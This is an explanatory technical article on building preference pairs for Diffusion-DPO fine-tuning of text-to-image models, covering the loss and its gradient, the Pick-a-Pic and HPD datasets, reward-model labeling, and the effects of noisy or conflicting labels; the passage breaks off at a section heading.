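# Preference pairs for training image diffusion models with DPO: human labels, reward-model labels and the model's own samples

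## What a preference pair does in Diffusion-DPO training

Diffusion-DPO fine-tunes a text-to-image model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two images. A person (or a program standing in for a person) has judged one image, the winner, to be better than the other, the loser. Wallace and colleagues published the method in 2024. They adapted it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues devised for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Diffusion-DPO uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, so nearly everything the model learns about what makes an image better comes from the pairs.

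### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise, and its training consists of practice at that task. The training program takes an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, picks a timestep $t$ at random between 0 and $T$ (often 1000), draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ rises, so a small $t$ leaves the image almost clean and the largest $t$ leaves pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, the timestep and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. Training lowers the squared difference $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, the denoising error. After training on many images and noise levels, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a prompt. The denoising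 error is also a rough proxy for the probability that the model assigns to the image, because lowering the error raises a lower bound on that probability.

Studies often start from one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. SD1.5 is the oldest and smallest, and uses a type of convolutional network called a U-Net. SDXL is a larger U-Net model that produces images of about 1024 by 1024 pixels. SD3, usually in its 2-billion-parameter Medium version, replaces the U-Net with a transformer and trains by flow matching, in which the noisy image lies on a straight line between the original image and noise, and the network predicts the direction of that line. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, derived the preference loss for flow matching and found that it has the same form as for diffusion, with errors in the predicted direction replacing errors in the predicted noise, so what follows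 applies to all three models. As Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, SD3-Medium's developers had already tuned it with DPO on 3 million human preferences, so experiments on it measure what new pairs add to old ones.

### The label and the Bradley-Terry model

Pretraining on captioned web images teaches a model to produce images like those on the web, which are not necessarily the images people like. Developers can continue the same training on selected good images, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT only gives the model examples to imitate, while a preference pair also gives it an example to move away from.

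To turn comparisons into a training signal, one needs some account of how people choose. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that each image has a hidden score $r(c, x)$ for its prompt, and that the chance of one image beating another depends on the difference:

$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

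Here $x^w$ is the winner and $x^l$ the loser. Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring image about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only the difference between scores matters. Under this model, two people can choose differently on the same pair without either making a mistake. A dataset that stores only "winner" and "loser" does not distinguish a near coin-flip from an obvious choice, although averaging the votes of several raters can preserve some of that information.

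The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences can be ranked on a single scale. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards General Preference Alignment* that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. They argue that a single scale may fail when the choices come from diverse groups, and a loss built on Bradley-Terry can then only reach a compromise.

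### From choices to denoising errors

The older route from preferences to a better generator has two stages. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores an image for a prompt, to the human choices. They then use reinforcement learning to push the generator toward high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. DPO merges the two stages. The generator in training is the policy, and a frozen copy, usually of its starting point, is the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known formula for the best policy under that penalised objective and solve it for the reward:

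$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty ties the policy to the reference. $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible output for the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. This is why the two images in a pair have to share a prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

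$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the logarithm in the reward formula, which compares the policy's probability for an image with the reference's. For a diffusion model these probabilities are intractable, since each one sums over every denoising path that could end in the image, and Diffusion-DPO approximates them with denoising errors. Karthik and colleagues write the result compactly. For either image, let

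$$s(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

be the policy's denoising error minus the reference's. A negative $s$ means that the policy now denoises that image better than the reference does. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x^w) - s(x^l)\,]\big)\big]$$

In this version $\beta$ absorbs the number of timesteps and a weighting over noise levels, so it is far larger than the $\beta$ used for language models. Li and colleagues give 2500 as an example.

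In each training step, the program draws a preference pair and a timestep, adds noise to both images, and runs the policy and the reference network on each noisy image. This produces four errors, as *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes for a model that draws handwritten characters. The program then updates only the policy. Implementations differ slightly in how they add noise. Karthik and colleagues define separate noise for each image, while Lai and colleagues use the same noise for both to reduce variance.

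When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero. The argument of the sigmoid is therefore 0, and the loss is 0.693 for every pair, regardless of its quality. If, after some training, the winner's error is 0.002 below the reference's and the loser's is 0.001 above it, then with a loss scale of 1000 the argument is $-1000 \times (-0.002 - 0.001) = 3$, and the loss drops to 0.049. The table adds three variations of this example. Its last column, the gradient weight, measures how strongly the pair still affects the model's update.

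| Winner's error against the reference | Loser's error against the reference | Loss scale | Argument | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −0.002 | +0.001 | 1000 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| +0.002 | −0.001 | 1000 | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| +0.001 | +0.004 | 1000 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| −0.002 | +0.001 | 2500 | 7.5 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

### What the gradient does with the two images

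The gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the loss, and training moves the policy's weights against it. For Diffusion-DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(x^w) - s(x^l)]\big)\;\nabla_\theta\big(\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x^l_t, t, c)\|^2\big)\Big]$$

Li and colleagues interpret this as weighted supervised fine-tuning in two directions. Ordinary training on the winner moves the policy toward that image, and the same training in reverse on the loser moves the policy away from it. The reference model enters only through the sigmoid, so it affects the size of the step but not its direction.

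The sigmoid term is the gradient weight in the table. It begins at one half for every pair, a property that *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives for language models. It shrinks as the policy comes to favour the winner and grows toward 1 if the policy shifts toward the loser. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. In image models the weight may shrink too soon. At a scale of 2500, changes of a few thousandths in the errors bring it almost to zero. Li and colleagues argue that training then appears to converge before the model has refined the fine detail. They replaced the sigmoid weight with a linear one that stays above zero, and let the reference slowly follow the policy. With both changes, they report better results than earlier variants on SD1.5, SDXL and SD3-Medium.

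The label determines only which image the model is trained toward and which it is trained away from. At the start of training, swapping the winner and the loser exactly reverses the update. Everything else about the update comes from the images themselves. Two identical images with the same noise produce no update, whatever the label, and if two images differ in only one respect, most of the training signal should in principle come from that difference.

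Very similar images carry a risk, however. The loss rewards a gap between the two errors, and there is more than one way to open a gap. In the table, a winner whose error has risen by 0.001 and a loser whose error has risen by 0.004 give the same loss of 0.049 as the healthier case. The policy has become worse at denoising both images, and the loss cannot tell. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, saw this happen on SD1.5: the errors on winners and losers both tended to climb while the gap between them kept widening, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on. Their explanation is a short calculation. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the winner's and the loser's errors. After a small step of size $\eta$, leaving out the common weight, the winner's error changes by roughly

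$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

If the two gradients point in unrelated directions, the second term vanishes and the winner's error falls. If they point the same way and the loser's is larger, the bracket turns negative and the winner's error rises. This is more likely when the two images are similar, because similar images tend to have similar gradients. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for video models, where training on near-identical pairs can lower the probability of the preferred clip. Fu and colleagues address this by scaling down the loser's gradient whenever it would raise the winner's error. The choice of images for each pair also matters, since a correct label does not prevent the problem.

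### The choices in building a pair

Making a preference pair means choosing the prompt, the source of each image, the labeler, any filter, and when to do all this. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a complete recipe in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*. They began with DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.8 million prompts written by real users. They removed offensive prompts, which left 83.67% of the collection, then dropped near-duplicates and sampled proportionally from 100 clusters of similar prompts to get 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model they meant to fine-tune generated two images from two random noise samples. A reward model, HPSv2.1, scored both images, and the one with the higher score became the winner.

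Preference pairs vary most in where their images come from. Images are on-policy if the current policy has just generated them, and off-policy if they come from other models or older versions of the same model. The original DPO recipe for language models samples both answers from the reference model. When the data came from a model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred answers. This reduces distribution shift, the difference between what the pairs contain and what the policy now produces. The two images in a pair can also come from different sources. In self-play, for instance, the loser is a sample from an earlier version of the model, and the winner is a good image from elsewhere.

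Lu and colleagues also kept the noise from which each image was generated, which most datasets discard. Standard Diffusion-DPO adds fresh random noise to a finished image, and they argue that the mismatch between this noise and the path the generator took adds needless variance. Using the original noise avoids the mismatch, but this is possible only for images whose noise was saved.

A person or a program can label a pair. The best-known public source of human labels is Pick-a-Pic, a large set of users' choices between generated images. If a program supplies the label, the pair is called synthetic, even when a person might have compared the same images. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of program that label pairs: reward models trained on human choices, general vision-language models asked to judge a pair, and the current diffusion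 model itself (self-training). A reward model gives each image a numerical score, so its labels come with a margin, the gap between the two scores, which a human choice alone lacks. The automatic scorers below are used both to label pairs and to evaluate the finished model.

| Scorer | What its score estimates |
|---|---|
| CLIP score | How closely the image matches the prompt, from a network trained on captioned images |
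| Aesthetic score | How attractive the image looks, without regard to the prompt |
| VQAScore | How likely a question-answering model is to say that the image shows what the prompt describes |
| ImageReward | Overall human preference, learned from about 137,000 expert comparisons |
| PickScore | Which image a Pick-a-Pic user would choose |
| HPSv2 and its update HPSv2.1 | Overall human preference, learned from choices between images from many generators |
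| HPSv3 | Overall human preference, from a newer vision-language model and a wider range of images |
| MPS | Human preference on separate dimensions such as aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt |

Karthik and colleagues warn that some of these scorers are stronger on visual quality and others on the match between text and image. A label therefore depends on the scorer as well as on the images. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compares most of the scorers in the table, and a few others, for inpainting, which is filling in a missing part of a picture.

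After labeling, a developer can discard pairs with a small margin, or keep every pair and weight each one by its margin. Lu and colleagues kept every pair and adjusted the loss scale according to the margin and the stage of training.

The remaining choice is when to make the pairs. Offline training uses pairs made before it begins, iterative training rebuilds them between rounds, and online training generates new ones at every step. These terms describe timing, while on-policy and off-policy describe where the images came from, but the literature does not always use them the same way. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025), for example, divides online methods into on-policy and off-policy ones and treats offline methods as a separate class. The pairs used by Lu and colleagues show why it helps to separate timing from origin. Their images come from the model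 they fine-tune, so the data match the policy at the first step, but the dataset stays fixed as the policy changes, so they match it less closely with every update.

Standard Diffusion-DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which mainly covers language models, describes this as one of DPO's main differences from reinforcement learning, which keeps producing new samples during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between the two, because it keeps the winner-and-loser format but draws its examples from the current model or one close to it. In the image method of Hu and colleagues, which takes this approach, the previous version of the policy generates both images in a pair and a judge chooses between them. New pairs can expose mistakes that were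 absent from an old dataset, though they can only include what the model is already able to draw. They also take more work to produce, since each pair requires two new images and an immediate judgment. People are too slow to judge pairs at every training step, so in practice a reward model does it.

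## How Pick-a-Pic was collected and what its pairs contain

Reward models that judge images and the first models trained with Diffusion-DPO both learned from human choices, and much of this work goes back to one dataset, Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) released it because, until then, usually only companies could gather image preferences in large numbers, and the public had no access to them. According to Stability AI's blog post *Pick-a-Pic*, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Stability AI built the dataset, and Stability AI donated the computing power. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) still counts Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and the HPD datasets (described below) as the primary source of supervision for aligning image generators.

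### How a session in the web app becomes a chain of pairs

Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of prompts and preferences logged from users of a free web app. A user types a prompt, and the app shows two images. The user picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user judges again, until they edit or clear the prompt. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images without ties and two images without ties. Two images with ties kept users engaged longest and produced the most agreement between raters.

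Because the preferred image stays on the screen, successive pairs share an image. A short session might look like this:

| Round | Images shown | User's choice | What the dataset stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A | A over B |
| 2 | A and C | A | A over C |
| 3 | A and D | D | D over A |
| 4 | D and E | Tie | A tie between D and E |

The four pairs in this session use only five images, whereas four independent pairs would need eight. The losing image is removed after each comparison, so an image can lose only once, but a good one can win many times. Diffusion-DPO would train the policy toward A twice and away from it once. The later rounds also differ from the first because the user compares a new image with one kept from an earlier round.

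The size of the dataset fits this pattern. The training set of the second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, has 959,040 comparisons and 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image, according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). If no comparisons shared images, they would need about 1.9 million. If each chain started with two new images and every later comparison added exactly one, the surplus of about 71,000 images would equal the number of chains, and the average chain would be 13 or 14 comparisons long. This rough estimate suggests that long chains are normal. The pairs therefore hold less independent information than the same number of pairs without shared images would.

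In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) object to treating such comparisons separately. Losing a single noisy comparison can push an image down even if it is one of the better images for its prompt, as might happen to A in the example. They listed all the images for each prompt, scored them with PickScore, and trained on up to 30 images at once. This uses the whole group but replaces the users' choices with a reward model's scores.

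### The users and the checks on them

Kirstain and colleagues recruited unpaid users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and consent to the release of their data. The researchers blocked a list of phrases associated with explicit content. They banned people who generated such content anyway, who ran several copies of the app at once, or who judged implausibly fast. They capped each user at 1,000 interactions and occasionally raised the cap.

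This arrangement has the advantage that the same person writes the prompt and judges the images. Someone who types "product photo of a sneakers" (an actual prompt from the dataset) has some picture in mind, and their choice reflects it, whereas a hired rater sees only the prompt. The label can therefore also depend on wishes that the prompt doesn't state, and this information is available to neither a rater nor the model in training.

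Nobody trained the users or told them what to look for, and Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some may have judged carelessly. Pham and colleagues add that the users were a self-selected community of online creators, whose prompts and stylistic tastes may differ from other people's. They also suspect that the app's loop of repeated comparisons introduces further biases.

Each choice has an anonymous user ID, so researchers can study differences between people. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fitted personalized rewards to the choices of the 631 users with the most pairs in the first release, holding out 50 pairs per user for testing. Diffusion-DPO normally ignores the user IDs and trains on all the choices as though one person had made them.

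### How many pairs there are

Studies cite different sizes for Pick-a-Pic because the app kept running and because researchers remove different records.

| Version | Comparisons | Prompts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything logged by the time of the 2023 paper | 968,965 | 66,798 | 6,394 |
| Training set studied in that paper | 583,747 | 37,523 | 4,375 |
| v2 training set, with ties | 959,040 | about 59,000 | not given |
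| v2 as used for DPO, without ties | 851,293 | 58,960 | not given |

The smaller training set is an earlier snapshot from which Kirstain and colleagues had removed explicit prompts and data from banned users. They set aside 500 examples for validation and 500 for testing, each with a different prompt from a different user, and kept those prompts out of the training set. The last row comes from *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which still used v2 to train recent fast generators. DPO needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so developers drop the ties. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) reports that 12% of pairs are ties, although the counts in the table imply 11%. Dropping them loses some information, since a tie is the only label in Pick-a-Pic that marks two images as about equally good.

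Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt on average, but the distribution is very uneven. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that 34.9% of the examples in the first release came from the 4.7% of prompts that occurred more than 50 times. In the training set of 583,747 examples, that would be roughly 1,800 prompts with an average of more than 100 comparisons each. When Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared. The Diffusion-DPO loss is a plain average over pairs, so without a similar correction, a few persistent users and popular prompts have a large influence on the result.

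### What a label can record besides the prompt

The app drew its images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and several early variants of SDXL. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 is a version of SD1.5 that its makers fine-tuned further. The app also varied the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each denoising step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once without it ($\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

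$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

At a guidance scale of $w = 1$, the guided prediction is the network's ordinary prediction, and higher values tend to give more vivid images. The comparisons for the test prompts alone involved 45 combinations of model and guidance scale, so the two images in a pair often differ in much more than their random noise.

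Kirstain and colleagues measured how guidance scale and choice of model affected users' preferences. When both images came from the alpha version of SDXL but at different guidance scales, images made at a scale of 9 usually beat images made at a scale of 3. In pairs that compared Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 2.1, users usually preferred Dreamlike. The researchers presented these results to show that the dataset can help people choose a model or a setting. The results also matter for training, because Diffusion-DPO uses the two images and the label without any information about which model or guidance scale produced each image.

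When a Dreamlike image beats one from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the user may have chosen it because it followed the prompt better, because Dreamlike is a stronger model overall, or because its photographic style is attractive. Training on the pair moves the policy toward all of these properties together. Dreamlike is a fine-tuned version of SD1.5, so when the policy is SD1.5, part of what looks like learned preference could be imitation of Dreamlike. If the preferred image was generated at a high guidance scale, training can also teach the network to produce by default a look that the user could have had by changing that setting.

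These tastes are not limited to the app's users. HPSv2, a scorer that Wu and colleagues trained on a separate dataset, ranked Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 first out of 20 generators in all four styles they tested. People may simply like such images, in which case the label correctly records a preference but is a poor guide to what made the image better for its particular prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed the same tendency in PickScore, which often chose prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of the prompt.

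A developer could avoid most of this by keeping only pairs whose images both come from the same model at the same guidance scale. The remaining differences would then come from the random noise. But this would leave fewer pairs, and images from the same model are more likely to resemble each other.

### HPDv2 and HPDv3

Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2) was collected in nearly the opposite way to Pick-a-Pic. Wu and colleagues hired 57 people, 50 to label images and 7 to check the labels. Candidates first ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and 61% were hired. Those hired had no special training in art. Labelers earned 20 yuan an hour and checkers earned 25.

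Labelers ranked images instead of choosing between pairs. For each of 107,515 training prompts, one person ranked four images, and each ranking yields six pairwise choices, or 645,090 in total. Another 153,000 choices come from a test set of 400 prompts, for which ten people each ranked the images, bringing the total to the 798,090 choices the dataset is known for. Its abstract describes them as choices on 433,760 pairs of images, but the datasheet shows that 433,760 is the number of images. Choices from a single ranking can never form a cycle, so this format hides cyclic preferences, which are one way that preferences can fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model.

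The prompts are also more controlled. Some are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The rest come from DiffusionDB, where users often add style words. For example, 28.5% of its prompts contain "artstation", the name of an art website, and about 15% name the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as short, plain sentences. The training images come from CogView2, DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, along with real COCO photographs.

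Unlike Pick-a-Pic's users, the labelers had written rules. If one image looked clearly better or the other was badly distorted, they had to choose the better-looking image, even if it matched the prompt less well. They compared how well the images matched the prompt only when both were about equally appealing. For the example prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guidelines rank a cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurry, badly malformed image. Training on that pair moves a model toward an image that gets the main detail of the prompt wrong.

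Pham and colleagues regard HPDv2 as less noisy than Pick-a-Pic but also less representative of what people ask for. They used PickScore to select 5,000 human-labeled pairs from each dataset, then trained SD1.5 and SDXL with DPO on each set. SDXL reached an average HPSv3 score of 7.01 with the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 6.49 with the HPDv2 pairs, and SD1.5 reached 5.15 and 4.79. PickScore ratings were also higher for the Pick-a-Pic versions, though PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic. Cleaner labels did not produce a better generator, but the images and prompts also differed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

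Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, extended HPDv2 into HPDv3, which has 1.17 million choices over 1.08 million images. They combined three sources:

- For HPDv2's prompts, they added images from newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Kolors and SD3.
- They selected 57,759 high-quality photographs from the internet, had a vision-language model caption them, and generated images from the captions. This lets people compare generated images with good photographs, which they could not do in HPDv2.
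- They collected 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users pick a favorite from four images on Discord, and turned those picks into pairs.

Paid annotators labeled the first two sources, with 9 to 19 people judging each pair. To qualify, an annotator had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues trained their scorer only on pairs with more than 95% annotator confidence, which removes many doubtful labels but also most of the pairs that people found close. The Midjourney labels resemble Pick-a-Pic's because each comes from one user judging images for their own prompt.

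Both HPD datasets were built mainly to train scorers, and many developers meet these human choices only indirectly, through HPSv2 or HPSv3.

### Other human-labeled sets

Several smaller open datasets cover newer generators or other kinds of images. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) used two of them in an eye-tracking study. Open-image-preferences contains human choices between images from FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A set from Rapidata covers DALL-E 3, Flux.1 Pro, Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.

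In *TASTE* (2026), professional designers judged AI-generated graphic design on several separate dimensions. This fills a gap that Wu and colleagues had pointed out in HPDv2, whose prompts neglect logos and graphic design, even though designers judge such work by their own criteria. Separate dimensions also help with the problem of the cat's ears, because a rater can mark an image as both more attractive and less accurate. To use such ratings for Diffusion-DPO, a developer still has to reduce them to one winner or train on each dimension separately.

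An earlier experiment, *GameLabel-10K* (2024), collected image labels from players of a mobile game. The players supplied just under 10,000 labels in three weeks, at an estimated cost of $8 in lost advertising revenue.

### Cost and aging

The usual figure for the cost of Pick-a-Pic v2 is about $50,000, or about five cents per comparison. It comes from Karthik and colleagues, who cite Otani and colleagues (2023) for it. Since the users worked for free, the figure is best read as an estimate of what paid raters would charge for the same number of comparisons. At the same price, the labels in *GameLabel-10K* would have cost about $500, so the estimate depends heavily on how one recruits people.

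The expense matters because human-labeled pairs go out of date. Karthik and colleagues point out that Pick-a-Pic's images are 512 by 512 pixels, while most newer models produce 1024 by 1024. Enlarging an old image adds no real detail, so a newer model can learn little about fine texture from it. HPDv2's Stable Diffusion and CogView2 images are also 512 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues did not study how resolution affects people's preferences.

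The generators also become outdated. A label means only that one image was better than the other, so the better of two images from 2023 may still be worse than what the policy already produces. Ma and colleagues criticized HPDv2 for this in 2025, since its newest generator was Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their own dataset, HPDv3, is now becoming outdated too. It includes images from FLUX.1-dev, whose successor, FLUX.2, came out before the end of 2025.

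Old pairs can still be useful to a stronger model. If both images are slightly blurry, the blur mostly cancels out in the gradient, at least early in training, and the policy learns from whatever made one of them better. Flaws that only the winner has are the problem. If the winner has a malformed hand and won because of its lighting, the update favors both the hand and the lighting. This could make a stronger policy worse, though a weak policy may lose little because its own hands are no better.

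Newer generators still produce such flaws. The eye-tracking study had to exclude pairs with severe artifacts, even though its images came from models such as FLUX.1 Dev and Midjourney 5.2. One response is to use real images as the winners. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) takes them from HPDv3 and ignores the dataset's human choices. Karthik and colleagues reused Pick-a-Pic's prompts, which still reflect what people want to see, but generated new images for them with SDXL, SD3-Medium and two other models, and used reward models to choose the winners.

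## Wrong, ambiguous and conflicting labels

The phrase "label noise" covers several things that can happen when a person chooses between two images. One is a mistake, where the user clicks on the wrong image, misunderstands the task or doesn't look carefully. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an apparent example from Pick-a-Pic, where the prompt asks for the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. They consider one image clearly better in both quality and match to the prompt, but the user chose the other.

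When two images are about equally good and the user picks one anyway, the label is close to random.

People also differ in taste. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people two fantasy illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred one and seven preferred the other. The Pick-a-Pic user who originally labeled the pair had chosen the same image as the seven, which may reflect that user's taste rather than a mistake.

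Finally, an image can be better on one quality and worse on another, like the cat with elf ears in HPDv2's guidelines. Even if the choice is sincere, training on it pushes the model in the wrong direction on the quality where the preferred image is worse.

A single stored choice looks the same whether the user picked the wrong image by accident, found the two images about equally good, or chose by taste. If users judged the same pair again, they would probably correct an accidental choice, might pick either image in a near-tie, and would tend to repeat a choice based on taste.

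### How well anyone can predict the choices

Kirstain and colleagues measured how well people and programs could predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic users on 500 held-out pairs. Human experts scored 68.0%, PickScore 70.5% and a random baseline 56.8%. These figures do not show that about a third of the labels are wrong.

One reason is the way the test handles ties. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's label, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing otherwise. The experts could declare a tie directly, while a scorer predicts one when the two probabilities it assigns differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each scorer on the validation set.

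The half points explain how a random baseline can exceed 50%. If a share $q$ of the pairs are ties, someone who answers "tie" every time earns

$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = 0.5 + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

This equals 56.8% when $q$ is 13.6%, which is close to the share of ties in Pick-a-Pic v2. It would also explain why the aesthetic score got exactly 56.8%, because the best threshold for a scorer unrelated to the users' choices is one that makes every prediction a tie. The experts' 68.0% is therefore about 11 points above the floor of 56.8%, and it includes half credits as well as full matches.

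The other reason is that the experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, saw only the user's prompt. They may have disagreed with a label because they didn't know what the user wanted, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

Missing intent cannot explain all of the experts' misses. PickScore has no access to the user's intent either, and it still beat the experts by 2.5 points, or about a dozen of the 500 examples. It had learned from hundreds of thousands of choices what the app's users tend to like, so some of the experts' misses were predictable from users' general tastes. Measuring slips more directly would require showing the same users the same pairs again after a delay.

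### One label for several qualities

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, looked for conflicts between qualities in Pick-a-Pic v2 by adding labels from four automatic scorers to each human label. The human labels correlated at 0.26 with PickScore, 0.13 with CLIP score, 0.10 with HPSv2 and only 0.0097 with the aesthetic score. Knowing which image the user chose therefore gives almost no information about which has the higher aesthetic score. This is consistent with the earlier test, in which the aesthetic score did not beat the random baseline.

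The researchers then trained SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on different selections of pairs, each containing 18% of the dataset, and averaged each model's win rates against the original SD1.5 across six scorers. The average was 66.7% for randomly chosen pairs, 59.0% for pairs with conflicting verdicts and 78.7% for pairs without conflicts, but training only on pairs without conflicts meant discarding 82% of the data.

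These numbers probably overstate the harm from conflicts. Four of the six scorers used for evaluation also determined which pairs counted as conflicting, so training on pairs where those four agreed with the user would raise their scores. A scorer's own mistakes also count as conflicts.

Jang and colleagues' method, MCDPO, keeps the conflicting pairs. During training, the network receives a list stating whether the image wins, loses or ties on each of the five judgments (the human label and the four scorers). It can learn that a user preferred an image despite its lower aesthetic score, without treating everything about that image as good. Training also presents each pair in reverse, with every win changed to a loss. At generation time, the developer requests a win on all five judgments. When trained only on conflicting pairs, MCDPO averaged 77.0% and ordinary DPO averaged 59.0%, so the pairs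 evidently contained useful information that a single label obscured. In a human evaluation on 100 prompts, raters put the MCDPO version trained on random pairs first 46.5% of the time and Diffusion-DPO first 7.1% of the time.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, also argue that single labels produce conflicting gradients. In a diffusion model, the conflict can depend on the timestep. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) considers a winner that has finer details than the loser but matches the prompt less well. Heavy noise hides the details, so the loser may be the better of the two noisy images, but Diffusion-DPO applies the same label at every noise level.

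### What a flipped label does to training

If a slip flips the label in the earlier example, where the policy had already learned to favor the winner, the argument of the sigmoid changes from 3 to −3. The loss rises from 0.049 to 3.049 and the gradient weight from 0.047 to 0.953. The gradient is then weighted about twenty times as heavily as with the correct label, and it moves the policy in the opposite direction.

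The ratio of the two weights is $\exp(3)$, and it grows exponentially with the policy's lead. Wrong labels therefore have the greatest relative influence on the pairs that the policy has learned best. If 20% of the labels on pairs like this one are wrong, the correct labels contribute $0.8 \times 0.047 = 0.038$ toward the true winner, and the wrong ones contribute $0.2 \times 0.953 = 0.191$ away from it. Training on such pairs shrinks the policy's lead until the argument is about 1.39, where the two contributions cancel. The policy then gives the true winner an 80% chance of being preferred, which equals the share of correct labels.

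The effect is milder early in training, while all pairs still have the same weight. Flipping 20% of the labels then leaves $0.8 - 0.2 = 60\%$ of the average signal. When Zhang and colleagues flipped a random 20% of Pick-a-Pic's labels, Diffusion-DPO raised the ImageReward scores of both SD1.5 and SDXL by about half as much as it did with the original labels.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

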